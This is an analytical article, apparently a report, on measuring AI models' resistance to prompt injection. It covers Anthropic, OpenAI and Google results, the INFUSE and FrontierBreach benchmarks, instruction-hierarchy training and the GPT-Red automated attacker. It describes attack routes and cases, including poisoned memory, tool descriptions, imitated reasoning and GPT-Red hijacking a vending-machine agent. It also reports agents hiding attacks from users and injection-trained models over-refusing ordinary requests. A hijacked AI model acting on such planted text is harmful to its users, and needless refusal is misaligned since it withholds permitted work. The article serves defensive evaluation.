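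A deployer needs to know both results, because the bounty alone would suggest that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are equally safe. In Shade's coding test, an attempt against Opus 4.8 was more than 20 times as likely to succeed as one against Sonnet 5. The two tests use different scenarios, so some of that gap may have nothing to do with the attacker.

Anthropic calls the bounty results a lower bound on the practical robustness of deployed systems, because its products add safeguards. That is reasonable for attackers who, like the contestants, have about a week. With more time, the same people would presumably find more attacks and could then share them.

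Anthropic first ran such a bounty for Opus 4.8. When it published the Opus 5 card in July 2026, it was still setting up the bounty for that model and promised to add the results later. The low July figures for Opus 5 therefore don't include results from a live contest in which people could look for the model's particular weaknesses.

### What happened when the attackers improved

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that no Shade attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, with or without thinking. The Mythos Preview system card repeated that result in April and reported that none succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 either, as long as thinking was on.

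Anthropic then used a stronger version of Shade. Against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking, it succeeded in 12.71% of attempts and broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. The cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 give no coding result for Opus 4.6 against this attacker. But the attacker also broke 23 scenarios with Opus 4.8, a later model in the same line, so it seems very unlikely that no attack would have succeeded against Opus 4.6.

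Something similar happened in three other tests. All the figures below are with thinking on.

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, computer use | 0 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts | 11 of 14 within 200 attempts |
| Sonnet 4.6, coding | 0 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | 36 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 2.06% of scenarios within 10 attempts | 80.41% within 10 attempts |
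| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% success within 15 attempts | 4.8% success within 15 attempts |

In the first case, Opus 4.5 had withstood every attack, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. The stronger attacker succeeded on its first attempt 28.0% of the time. In the browser case, professional red-teamers replaced an automated attacker that tried ten texts in each of 389 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.29% to 45.81%, though the professionals also worked in more complex environments.

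The first three rises are partly due to attacks being developed against specific models. The new browser attacks came from people working directly against Opus 4.6, and Shade had trained on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says for this reason that Sonnet 4.6's coding rate isn't directly comparable with those of newer models. That is a good reason not to rank Sonnet 4.6 below Opus 4.8 on that test. But the earlier zero is still not good evidence of resistance, because a real attacker can practise on whichever model a company has deployed.

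The rise for Opus 5 is smaller and has a different cause. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 reports results from an enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, up from 28 and 1,130. Anthropic now leaves out any model that Gray Swan's contestants targeted, so Opus 5 was not one of their targets. Even so, the attack success rate against it on a single attempt doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%. Within 15 attempts, the overall rate was 4.8%. If the original 28 scenarios still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5%.

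Anthropic also now requires outside testers to leave its general blocking classifiers on, and in some scenarios these pass the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had done worse than Opus 5 on the benchmark in July, so these handovers could have raised the attack success rate for Opus 5. But in the Fable 5.1 tests, attacks succeeded about as often when an older model answered (0.06%) as when Fable 5.1 did (0.07%), so the new scenarios and attacks more likely explain the increase.

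Anthropic deserves credit for replacing tests that its models had mastered and for publishing the results, which made its own products look worse. The record also shows that when a model's figure falls to zero or close to it, the developer usually needs to test with a stronger attacker.

### What a zero supports

The Decoder described Opus 5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software, where no attack succeeded in the browser test with auto mode on. A test with no successful attacks can only put an upper bound on the true success rate, even for attackers no stronger than those tested.

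If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n* for large *n*. With ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all, the limit is about 0.23% per attempt.

That calculation treats all 1,290 attempts as independent, but they aren't fully independent. The ten attempts in each scenario share the same task, page and tools, so if the agent resists one, it will probably resist the others. At the extreme, if all ten always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 129 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 2.3%, the same as the limit on the share of breakable scenarios.

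Even at the lower limit of 0.23% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once. The test recorded no successes, but it was too small to rule out a risk this high.

A confidence limit also applies only to the attacks in the test. Sonnet 4.6's April result in coding was no successful attacks in about 8,000 attempts, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.037% per attempt. Against the stronger version of Shade, the rate was 12.71%, more than 300 times that limit. The limit was calculated correctly, but it accounts only for chance and does not allow for a better attacker.

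A provider with these results can accurately say that none of 1,290 attempts by professional red-teamers succeeded with auto mode on, with ten attempts allowed in each scenario. It could also report the 2.3% limit. The evidence does not support the phrase "nearly immune".

### Whether real attackers get to retry

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. How much this matters depends on how often defenders notice a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders catch the attacker after each failure with probability *d*. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are caught will succeed with probability *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

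If *p* is 0.4%, the latest single-attempt success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and the defender catches half of all failed attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.8%. It rises to 3.9% if the defender catches one failed attempt in ten, and to 28.7% if it catches one in a hundred. Detection limits the attacker to roughly 1 ÷ *d* tries, where *d* is the share of failed attempts caught.

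Failed attacks can go unnoticed, though. When the hidden paragraph in the inbox example fails, the agent writes its summary and the user sees nothing unusual. Someone will notice only if the model mentions the injection or the deployer records and reviews suspicious content. So Anthropic's argument is weak unless the deployer monitors its agents.

Detection is also a smaller problem for an attacker who spreads attempts over many targets, for example by planting text on a public web page. Anthropic's September card gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, about four of the thousand agents would follow the email's instructions.

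Those four would probably not be spread evenly over time. The attempts are copies of one text sent to the same model, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If one text in a hundred worked 40% of the time and the rest never worked, the average would still be 0.4%, but the text that worked would take over about 400 agents in a day. A deployer that had seen no incidents for a year therefore could not safely conclude that its agent was resistant.

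An attacker can also test different texts first and send only the best one. Shade's attempts succeeded 7.5% of the time in the one vulnerable computer-use scenario. If the attacker's chosen text worked at the same rate, they could take over about 75 agents with a thousand emails.

Whether the attacker can practise depends on the product. A bank's internal agent, built on private tools and instructions, gives outsiders little to practise on, and a stranger may get only a few emails through before someone blocks the address. For that attacker, Anthropic is right that 200 attempts on known scenarios is generous. But if a browser extension or inbox assistant is on general sale, an attacker can buy a copy and make far more than 200 attempts on it before the first email reaches a victim. Anthropic warned in its system card for Opus 4.5 that determined attackers with enough time would probably do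 better than its figures suggest.

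## Which kinds of content the figures cover

An attacker who buys a copy of an agent to practise on can also find out which kind of content its model handles worst, and the differences can be large. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that with extended thinking on and no safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded in coding and 29.7% in a browser. Anyone who took either figure for the model's general rate would be badly misled.

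### Browser results without safeguards

Anthropic kept the 129 environments in its browser test out of training. The agent runs in the Claude Cowork harness and encounters the planted instructions in screenshots or page text. Each environment gets ten attack attempts. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, then the number of environments where at least one did.

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
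|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 1.01% (7 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 4.30% (15 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 17.8% (60 of 129) |

With thinking on, only Sonnet 5 did better than Mythos 5 in coding, and only Opus 5 did better in computer use. In the browser, Mythos 5 was barely better than Opus 4.8. The other three models had attack success rates three to seven times higher in the browser than in coding. If Mythos 5 had followed that pattern, its browser rate would have been about 1.4% to 3%. A few unusual pages can't explain why its actual rate was higher, because attackers succeeded at least once in more than half of the browser environments, and over half of their attempts in those environments succeeded.

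Extended thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tests but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser tests, where the number of broken environments rose from 60 to 81. If the environments were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Thinking made little difference to Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 in the browser, so a deployer can't assume that it helps or hurts in general.

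Anthropic explains neither result in the Opus 5 card. In an earlier post about its browser extension, Anthropic said browsers are risky because an agent can use them to visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. But that applies to every model, so it can't explain why attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5.

In the computer-use test, where Mythos 5 also worked through a graphical interface, only 0.82% of attempts succeeded. This makes it less likely that its browser result came from difficulty recognising injections in screenshots. A change in training is at best part of the explanation. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 after Mythos 5 and may have trained them on more browser attacks, but Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had a browser rate of only 5.9%.

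A model that reasons at length has more chances to detect that a request came from a web page, but it also produces more text in which the request can come to look like part of the task. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, or why that would vary with the channel.

The coding and browser tests also used different attackers, tasks and harnesses, so the gap between a model's two rates reflects all of these differences. Comparisons between models within the browser test are more reliable because every model ran in the same environments.

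### Channels without a published rate

When VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four companies in spring 2026, Anthropic had published injection rates for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI had published a score only for connectors, and Google had published no rate for any channel. Meta had tested its separate filtering software on a public benchmark, a test that doesn't measure how well a model resists injection on its own. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again divides its own tests into coding, computer use and browser use.

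The table lists some ways an attacker's text can reach a model and shows whether the Opus 5 or GPT-5.5 card gives a rate for each.

| Channel | Example of planted text | Card with a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding environments | A comment in a source file | Opus 5 |
| Desktop screenshots | Text in an application window | Opus 5 |
| Web pages | Hidden text on a page | Opus 5, with screenshots and page text combined |
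| Connectors | A document in a linked account | GPT-5.5, known attacks only |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains a tool to the model | Neither |
| Stored memory | A note saved in an earlier session | Neither |
| Messages from other agents | A summary containing a planted instruction | Neither |
| Audio | Speech in a recording | Neither |

Anthropic's tests cover only instructions hidden in tool results, not those in tool descriptions. When a deployer connects an agent to an outside tool, the harness usually adds a description of the tool to the model's input so the model knows when to use it. Whoever wrote the tool controls that text, and the model reads it before calling any tool. A model might be more likely to follow instructions in a description than in a tool result, because descriptions are supposed to affect what the model does.

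An attack that uses an agent's stored memory can take effect after a short test has ended. Suppose an attacker uses a web page to get an agent to save a note that the user's accountant has a new email address. Nothing harmful happens that day, so a test that ends with the session would probably record a failed attack. A month later, the user asks the agent to send the accountant a tax return. The web page is no longer in the model's input, and the address looks like something the user once told the agent.

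Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues provide some outside evidence on messages between agents. About one attack in eight succeeded against groups of agents with no added protection. Anthropic measured how well groups of agents search the web and write programs, but gives no injection rate for them. It also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the card's alignment assessment, and the review cited internal reports suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without verifying them. That finding did not come from an injection test, but an attacker's false claim could reach the user in the same way.

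A voice agent may also have to tell its user's speech from a stranger's or from a recording playing nearby, which the rates for text and images don't measure. Rates for these missing channels could be low, but a deployer can't infer that from the channels that providers have tested.

### Attacks through files, logs and terminal output

Even an agent that works only in a terminal takes in several kinds of content. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 tasks for such an agent, including fixing bugs, setting up servers and organising files. It also contains 56 attacks with goals such as stealing credentials, granting an account administrator rights or installing a malicious package. The attacker plants text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives. The benchmark tracks 12 routes by which content then reaches the model, such as logs, error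 messages and repository metadata.

Across 19 models, the average attack success rate was 19.6%. Individual rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sonnet 4.6's rate is unreliable because a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness. Without that model, the average would be 20.5%. The average includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open-weight models but not Opus 5, Mythos 5 or any version of GPT-5.6, so it is a poor guide to the strongest models now on sale.

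Nguyen and colleagues conclude that newer models are not consistently safer. The attack success rate was 16.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4. Limited capability probably lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It completed only 17.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5, and may have been unable to complete some of the attackers' tasks too.

The rate rose from 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 41.9% for the 3.1 preview. The older model was not tested on one group of 20 attacks that seem harder to resist than the rest, so the comparison is not quite fair. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a rate of 46.5% on that group and 33.8% overall. In Anthropic's Haiku line, the rate fell from 18.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 8.4% for Haiku 4.5. Buyers have good reason to check the rate before upgrading, although these results don't show that models are getting worse.

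GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried it out. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a deployer who checks for hijacked agents by looking for unfinished work would miss most such cases.

The task affected attack success at least as much as the model did. Averaged over models, attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time in a technical-writing task and 4.6% in an image-processing task, although the agent used the same terminal in both. A single rate for "coding" therefore doesn't show how widely results vary between tasks.

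Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack success rates (r ≈ 0.50). But when Nguyen and colleagues compared runs of the same model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack. The longest tasks allowed 60 steps, so these results don't show what happens when an agent works for a whole day. Such an agent would at least read more outside content and have more chances to encounter an injection.

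Changing the harness also changed the results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple harness and repeated them in a coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the simple harness too, since all 456 were chosen because they had succeeded once. Even so, the 19.6% is a poor estimate for either product.

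### Office work and a security vendor's test

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, covers longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor ran all models at medium effort with *k* = 5, presumably meaning five attempts per test case.

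| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

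Opus 5's rate of 10.0% is five times the 2.0% in Anthropic's July card, although Gray Swan's benchmark allowed 15 attempts. The office tasks may be harder to defend, or PromptArmor may have used better attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3 by more than the margins of error, which also supports the finding from INFUSE about newer models.

These results come from a vendor, PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in high attack success rates. It advertises FrontierBreach as having the leading rates against models from every provider. It also calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but iAfrica reports successful attacks on that model in Gray Swan's tracker too. The order of the models is more credible than the rates, because the tracker also puts the two Gemini 4 models slightly ahead of Anthropic's. The margins of error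 for Carbon and Argon overlap, so the test doesn't show which is more resistant.

### What counts as a successful attack

Rates also vary between channels because testers define success differently. In Anthropic's browser test, a program decides whether an injection worked, while Gray Swan's competition counted an attack only if it worked and the agent also hid it from the user. That extra condition roughly halved the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

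Nguyen and colleagues scored their runs in two ways. A program looked for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server. A language model also read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced what the agent did or decided. It counted an attack as successful even if the agent began to follow the instruction but never finished. The average attack success rate was 19.6% according to the language model and 15.4% according to the program.

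The two methods disagreed on 10.8% of the runs that had both scores, which included runs with added defences. Of these runs, 12.8% were successes by both methods and 23.6% by at least one. A tester could therefore nearly double the success rate by requiring success by either method instead of both, without changing the model or the attacks.

The choice of method can also change the ranking. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the 19 models according to the judge (3.2%), but only the seventh lowest according to the program (11.4%). Neither method is clearly right. The program sometimes counted ordinary work as an attack because the agent wrote a file or contacted a server in a way that matched the pattern. The judge missed 24 of 60 runs in which human reviewers found that the agent had complied, but that sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge's usual error rate is probably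 lower.

In its earlier browser test, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, calculated only over the attacks the model encountered. To estimate how many incidents to expect, a deployer would also need to know how often its agent will encounter planted text.

### Whether a few channels can stand for the rest

A provider could reply that all these channels share one weakness. If models judge authority by how a passage sounds, as Ye and colleagues argue, a persuasive passage should work equally well in an email or a log file. Testing three or four channels would then be enough to measure the weakness in all of them.

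There is evidence of a shared weakness. For example, the "holodeck" text worked in about half of the scenarios in Gray Swan's competition. Nguyen and colleagues also found that one general measure helped against text planted in different places. They told the agent to ignore instructions in files, terminal output and other outside data, and repeated this after every step. On tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded in them, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%.

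But a shared weakness can produce different rates, because a provider can train a model to resist attacks in one setting without making it equally resistant in others. Mythos 5 had rates below 1% in both coding and computer use but nearly 30% in the browser, more than 30 times as high. Defences that work in one setting can also fail in another. When Nguyen and colleagues added two classifiers designed to catch harmful chat messages, about 44% of attacks on the same difficult tasks still succeeded.

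A provider could test whether a few channels can represent the others by planting the same text in several channels while keeping the task, the attacker and the harness the same. Similar rates across channels for many such texts would justify the generalization. Anthropic's tests can't show this, because the attackers and tasks change along with the channel. VentureBeat is therefore right to advise treating a channel as untested if the provider has published no rate for it, even when the same model has done well in other channels.

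## What training models to rank instructions delivers

Providers cannot train a model separately on every channel an attacker might use, so the instruction hierarchy is meant to teach it one rule for all of them, which is to prioritize instructions according to who gave them. Most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from OpenAI.

### The ranking

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks system instructions, which come from the provider, highest, followed by instructions from the developer, the business that builds the product, and then the user's. Tool results have no authority of their own. An email may show what its sender wants, but that alone gives the model no reason to do it.

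*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed training models to rank instructions. It compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. Its ranking had three levels, and OpenAI later added a level for developers. The results come from training GPT-3.5, so they are now of historical interest only.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states OpenAI's rule mathematically. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the system. If some response satisfies both level *i* and every instruction already accepted from higher levels, then *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ. Otherwise, the model ignores level *i* and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁. For example, if the developer requires a particular data format and the user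 asks for a poem, the model should write the poem in that format. If the developer has banned a word and the user demands it, the model should still not use it.

Read literally, this rule would not stop the inbox attack, because a single response can both write the user's summary and forward the confidential messages, so the two instructions don't conflict. The Model Spec avoids this problem by giving tool results no authority. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues also covered such cases by training models to ignore lower-ranking requests for unrelated tasks as well as opposing ones. But the model then has to judge which tasks are unrelated.

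The ranking also depends on the harness labeling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that a trained model gives text more influence once it carries a privileged label. If a deployer's harness pastes web pages into the developer's message, the training therefore helps an attacker who has planted instructions in those pages.

### How a model learns it

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model first wrote task outlines, each with a high-ranking instruction (such as never to reveal a PIN), an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program to check whether an answer obeyed the instruction. The researchers tested each program on sample answers and then reviewed the tasks by hand.

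A second model, with no safety guardrails, wrote a message to fill the slot, saw whether GPT-5-Mini broke the rule, and revised the message within a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answered the final message several times and received a reward for each answer that followed the higher-ranking instruction. The attacking model never changed, but its messages became harder to resist because it was revising them against GPT-5-Mini as GPT-5-Mini improved.

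The tasks were deliberately easy. If the high-ranking instruction had required difficult mathematics, GPT-5-Mini might have failed for lack of skill, and it would have learned little from the reward about which instructions to prioritize.

A model can also earn a high score on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the high-ranking message gives a password and says it is not confidential, so a refusal counts as a failure. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also says that training data must include compatible instructions as well as conflicting ones.

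Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the harmless requests. Its average robustness was slightly higher (95.7% compared with 94.1%), but it scored lower on avoiding needless refusals (83.1% compared with 95.0%) and on helpfulness (61.3% compared with 77.3%). A provider that published only robustness scores would make the worse model look better.

### What the training changed

Across 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The gains varied widely, as these four results show.

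| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions against user's | 83% | 95% |
| System instructions against developer's | 86% | 86% |
| Planted instructions, OpenAI's own fixed attacks | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |

A provider could truthfully advertise the third row as perfect resistance to prompt injection on its internal test. The fourth row suggests a much smaller improvement. The second row shows that a model can learn to rank one pair of levels without getting better at another. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and builds training examples for all ten possible pairs.

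Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers to attack the model on its training tasks. For each combination of task type and system, the successful attackers shared a bounty, usually $510. The workers refined their attacks as they went. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained version (an average of 52, compared with 33). This is good evidence that the training made direct injection harder for people, at least on tasks like those used in training.

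The researchers then kept the trained model fixed and used reinforcement learning to improve an attacker against it. The attack success rate started low and gradually climbed. So the training had made attacks harder, but an attacker who could keep practising on the finished model still made progress.

### How GPT-Red works

In the first experiment, the attacking model stayed the same while the defender learned. Guo and colleagues suggested training both at once. OpenAI did this on a far larger scale with GPT-Red, an attacker built from GPT-5.5. For this, OpenAI used about as much computing power as it had recently used for reinforcement learning on its production GPT-5 models.

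Each round of this self-play starts with an ordinary agent task, such as researching a question on the web, and a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, such as obtaining private data. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It receives the user's latest message and the original content, tests drafts on the defender, and submits a final version. The defender then continues its task with that text in place.

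GPT-Red earns a reward only if its text stays within the rules of the scenario and achieves the goal. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. If it depended only on resisting attacks, the defender could learn to stop work whenever it opened a web page. Training updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow style of attack, so OpenAI used a varied group of defenders. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

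GPT-Red has some advantages over a real attacker. It can query its target directly, and it sometimes sees a full record of the target's actions and the probabilities the target assigned to each token. An outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely have those probabilities. But OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns, so its results are weaker evidence about resistance to those kinds of attack.

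### The comparison with human testers

GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, partly because it could test its attacks on the target. OpenAI gave the same job to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, and that further gain is the best measure of what its training added.

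OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may think of kinds of attack that it has not tried.

GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one case of attacks practised in simulation working on a real product.

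### How its attacks enter training

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks with GPT-5.6's other training tasks. It measured how often each attack in a set worked, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Earlier versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper but GPT-5.3 according to its web page.

The clearest improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to follow the instruction hierarchy, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker. A provider could therefore have truthfully told a customer in 2025 that GPT-5.1 had learned to rank its instructions, even though the model failed against about 19 in 20 of these attacks.

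### GPT-5.6 Sol's direct and indirect results

GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 75 times as often as its direct ones, at 3.77% compared with 0.05% in TechRepublic's report.

The direct tests are easier for a well-trained model because a higher-ranking message contains the rule it must keep. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model can treat any request for the PIN as a conflict. But a user who asks an agent to summarize an inbox rarely lists what it must not do, so the agent has to infer from the request that forwarding mail isn't part of the task.

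A model also has to use the content it reads. A bug report may legitimately tell a coding agent which command reproduces the fault, and a colleague's email may contain the instructions that the user wants carried out. A model can ignore a user who tries to cancel the developer's rules and still finish its work, but it would be of little use as an agent if it ignored everything in a document that looked like an instruction. Near-perfect scores on direct injection therefore don't show that a model will judge well which instructions in a document to follow.

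The 3.77% is an attack success rate, which OpenAI calculates by dividing successful attacks by all queries to the defender. It doesn't show how many scenarios GPT-Red broke, so it can't be compared with the 84% scenario rate for GPT-5.1.

### Whether GPT-5.6 learned to resist one attacker

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to score it, so a good score may reflect familiarity with those attacks rather than general resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI recognised this risk and set aside several kinds of material for testing.

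| Test | Who wrote the attacks | What GPT-5.6 had not seen in training | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks, held-out task sets and all agentic coding | GPT-Red | The attacks or tasks | Just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Copy of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red | The scenarios | Over 96% |
| Recorded attacks from the same competition | People | The attacks and scenarios | 100%, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

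The first row is encouraging in one respect, because during training the model became more robust on attacks and tasks it had never practised. The row also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test, since nearly half the attacks in the hardest set still worked. OpenAI chose some of these attacks for their strength, and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score, so this figure does not estimate an ordinary failure rate. But citing it beside the claim "trained to resist" would be fairer than citing the 3.77% alone.

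In the first two rows, the attacks or scenarios are new but the attacker is the same. The third row has a different attacker but reuses old attacks. Human attackers had succeeded only 13% of the time against GPT-5.1, so a later model had little room to improve. GPT-5.6's perfect score shows that it resists the attacks people tried in 2025, but not whether it would resist new ones they developed against it.

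The order of training also favoured the defender. GPT-Red finished training against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on its attacks. GPT-Red could still adjust its drafts during the test, but it had never trained against GPT-5.6. Guo and colleagues' reversed experiment shows why this order matters. A harder test would be to resume GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 and publish the success rate it reached. Only OpenAI can run this test, because it keeps GPT-Red internal.

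There is some evidence that the training carries over to other attackers. Ye and colleagues independently discovered one of GPT-Red's methods, which is to imitate a model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that scores on its older test of known attacks through search and function calling rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for Sol. However, known attacks are the ones a provider is most likely to have prepared for, and Sol did much worse than the Claude models on Gray Swan's outside benchmark.

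The next model provides a better check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra's training scaled up the GPT-Red approach. In OpenAI's own indirect tests, robustness rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three.

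The two measures allow different numbers of attempts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference between their results. If every attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark had the same independent chance of success, the rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.5. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, so even this smaller gain may not all come from training. Both tests show an improvement, but it appears several times larger on OpenAI's test, which uses the same attacker as the training.

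OpenAI already takes half the prompts in each of Astra's fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that supplied no training data. Testing prompt injection the same way would give stronger evidence of resistance than a further improvement against GPT-Red.

### Adversarial training for Gemini

Google DeepMind describes its method in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Its researchers built conversations in which the model used tools, inserted strong injections with an automated attacker, and paired the conversations with secure responses. They kept these responses as close as possible to what the model would have written anyway, to reduce the risk of making the model worse at ordinary work. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning. Google used this procedure to develop Gemini 2.5.

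Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in Gray Swan's competition, and the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it in every scenario. The training may still have helped, since the model might have done worse without it. But a buyer who knew only that Google had trained the model against injections would have had no reason to expect it to come last. Most leading providers now train against injections in some form, so claiming to do so does little to distinguish one model from another.

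### The cost in usefulness

Training a model to distrust what it reads can make it too suspicious. If a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in a manager's email, an oversensitive model will treat the requests as an injection and refuse, or stop to ask about each one. Testers reported this kind of oversensitivity in Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also had the lowest attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test, but a deployer can't tell from that rate alone how much of the resistance comes from recognising attacks and how much from general suspicion.

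Even a small increase in false alarms can disrupt many tasks, because most content is harmless. If an agent handles 100,000 messages and 100 of them contain injections, training that cuts the attack success rate from 4% to 1% prevents three takeovers. If that training also makes the agent mishandle 0.5% of the harmless messages, about 500 ordinary tasks go wrong. That trade-off may well be worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but a deployer whose agent only sorts newsletters would probably prefer the less cautious model.

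Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini's scores in science and mathematics hardly changed after training. Its win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These losses are fairly small, though customers might notice them.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for training with GPT-Red, saying that normal capabilities were unaffected and that its tests for excessive refusal showed the gains came from better resistance. It gives no figures for either. Since the harmless requests made such a difference in the earlier experiment, providers should report a refusal score with any robustness score.

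Training can also make a deployer's own precautions less useful. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the high-ranking instruction after untrusted text helped the original GPT-5-Mini with only a slight loss of capability. For the trained version, simple additions like this brought small gains with a larger loss of capability, and some lowered robustness. A deployer who moves to a newer model should therefore test whether old defensive prompts still help.

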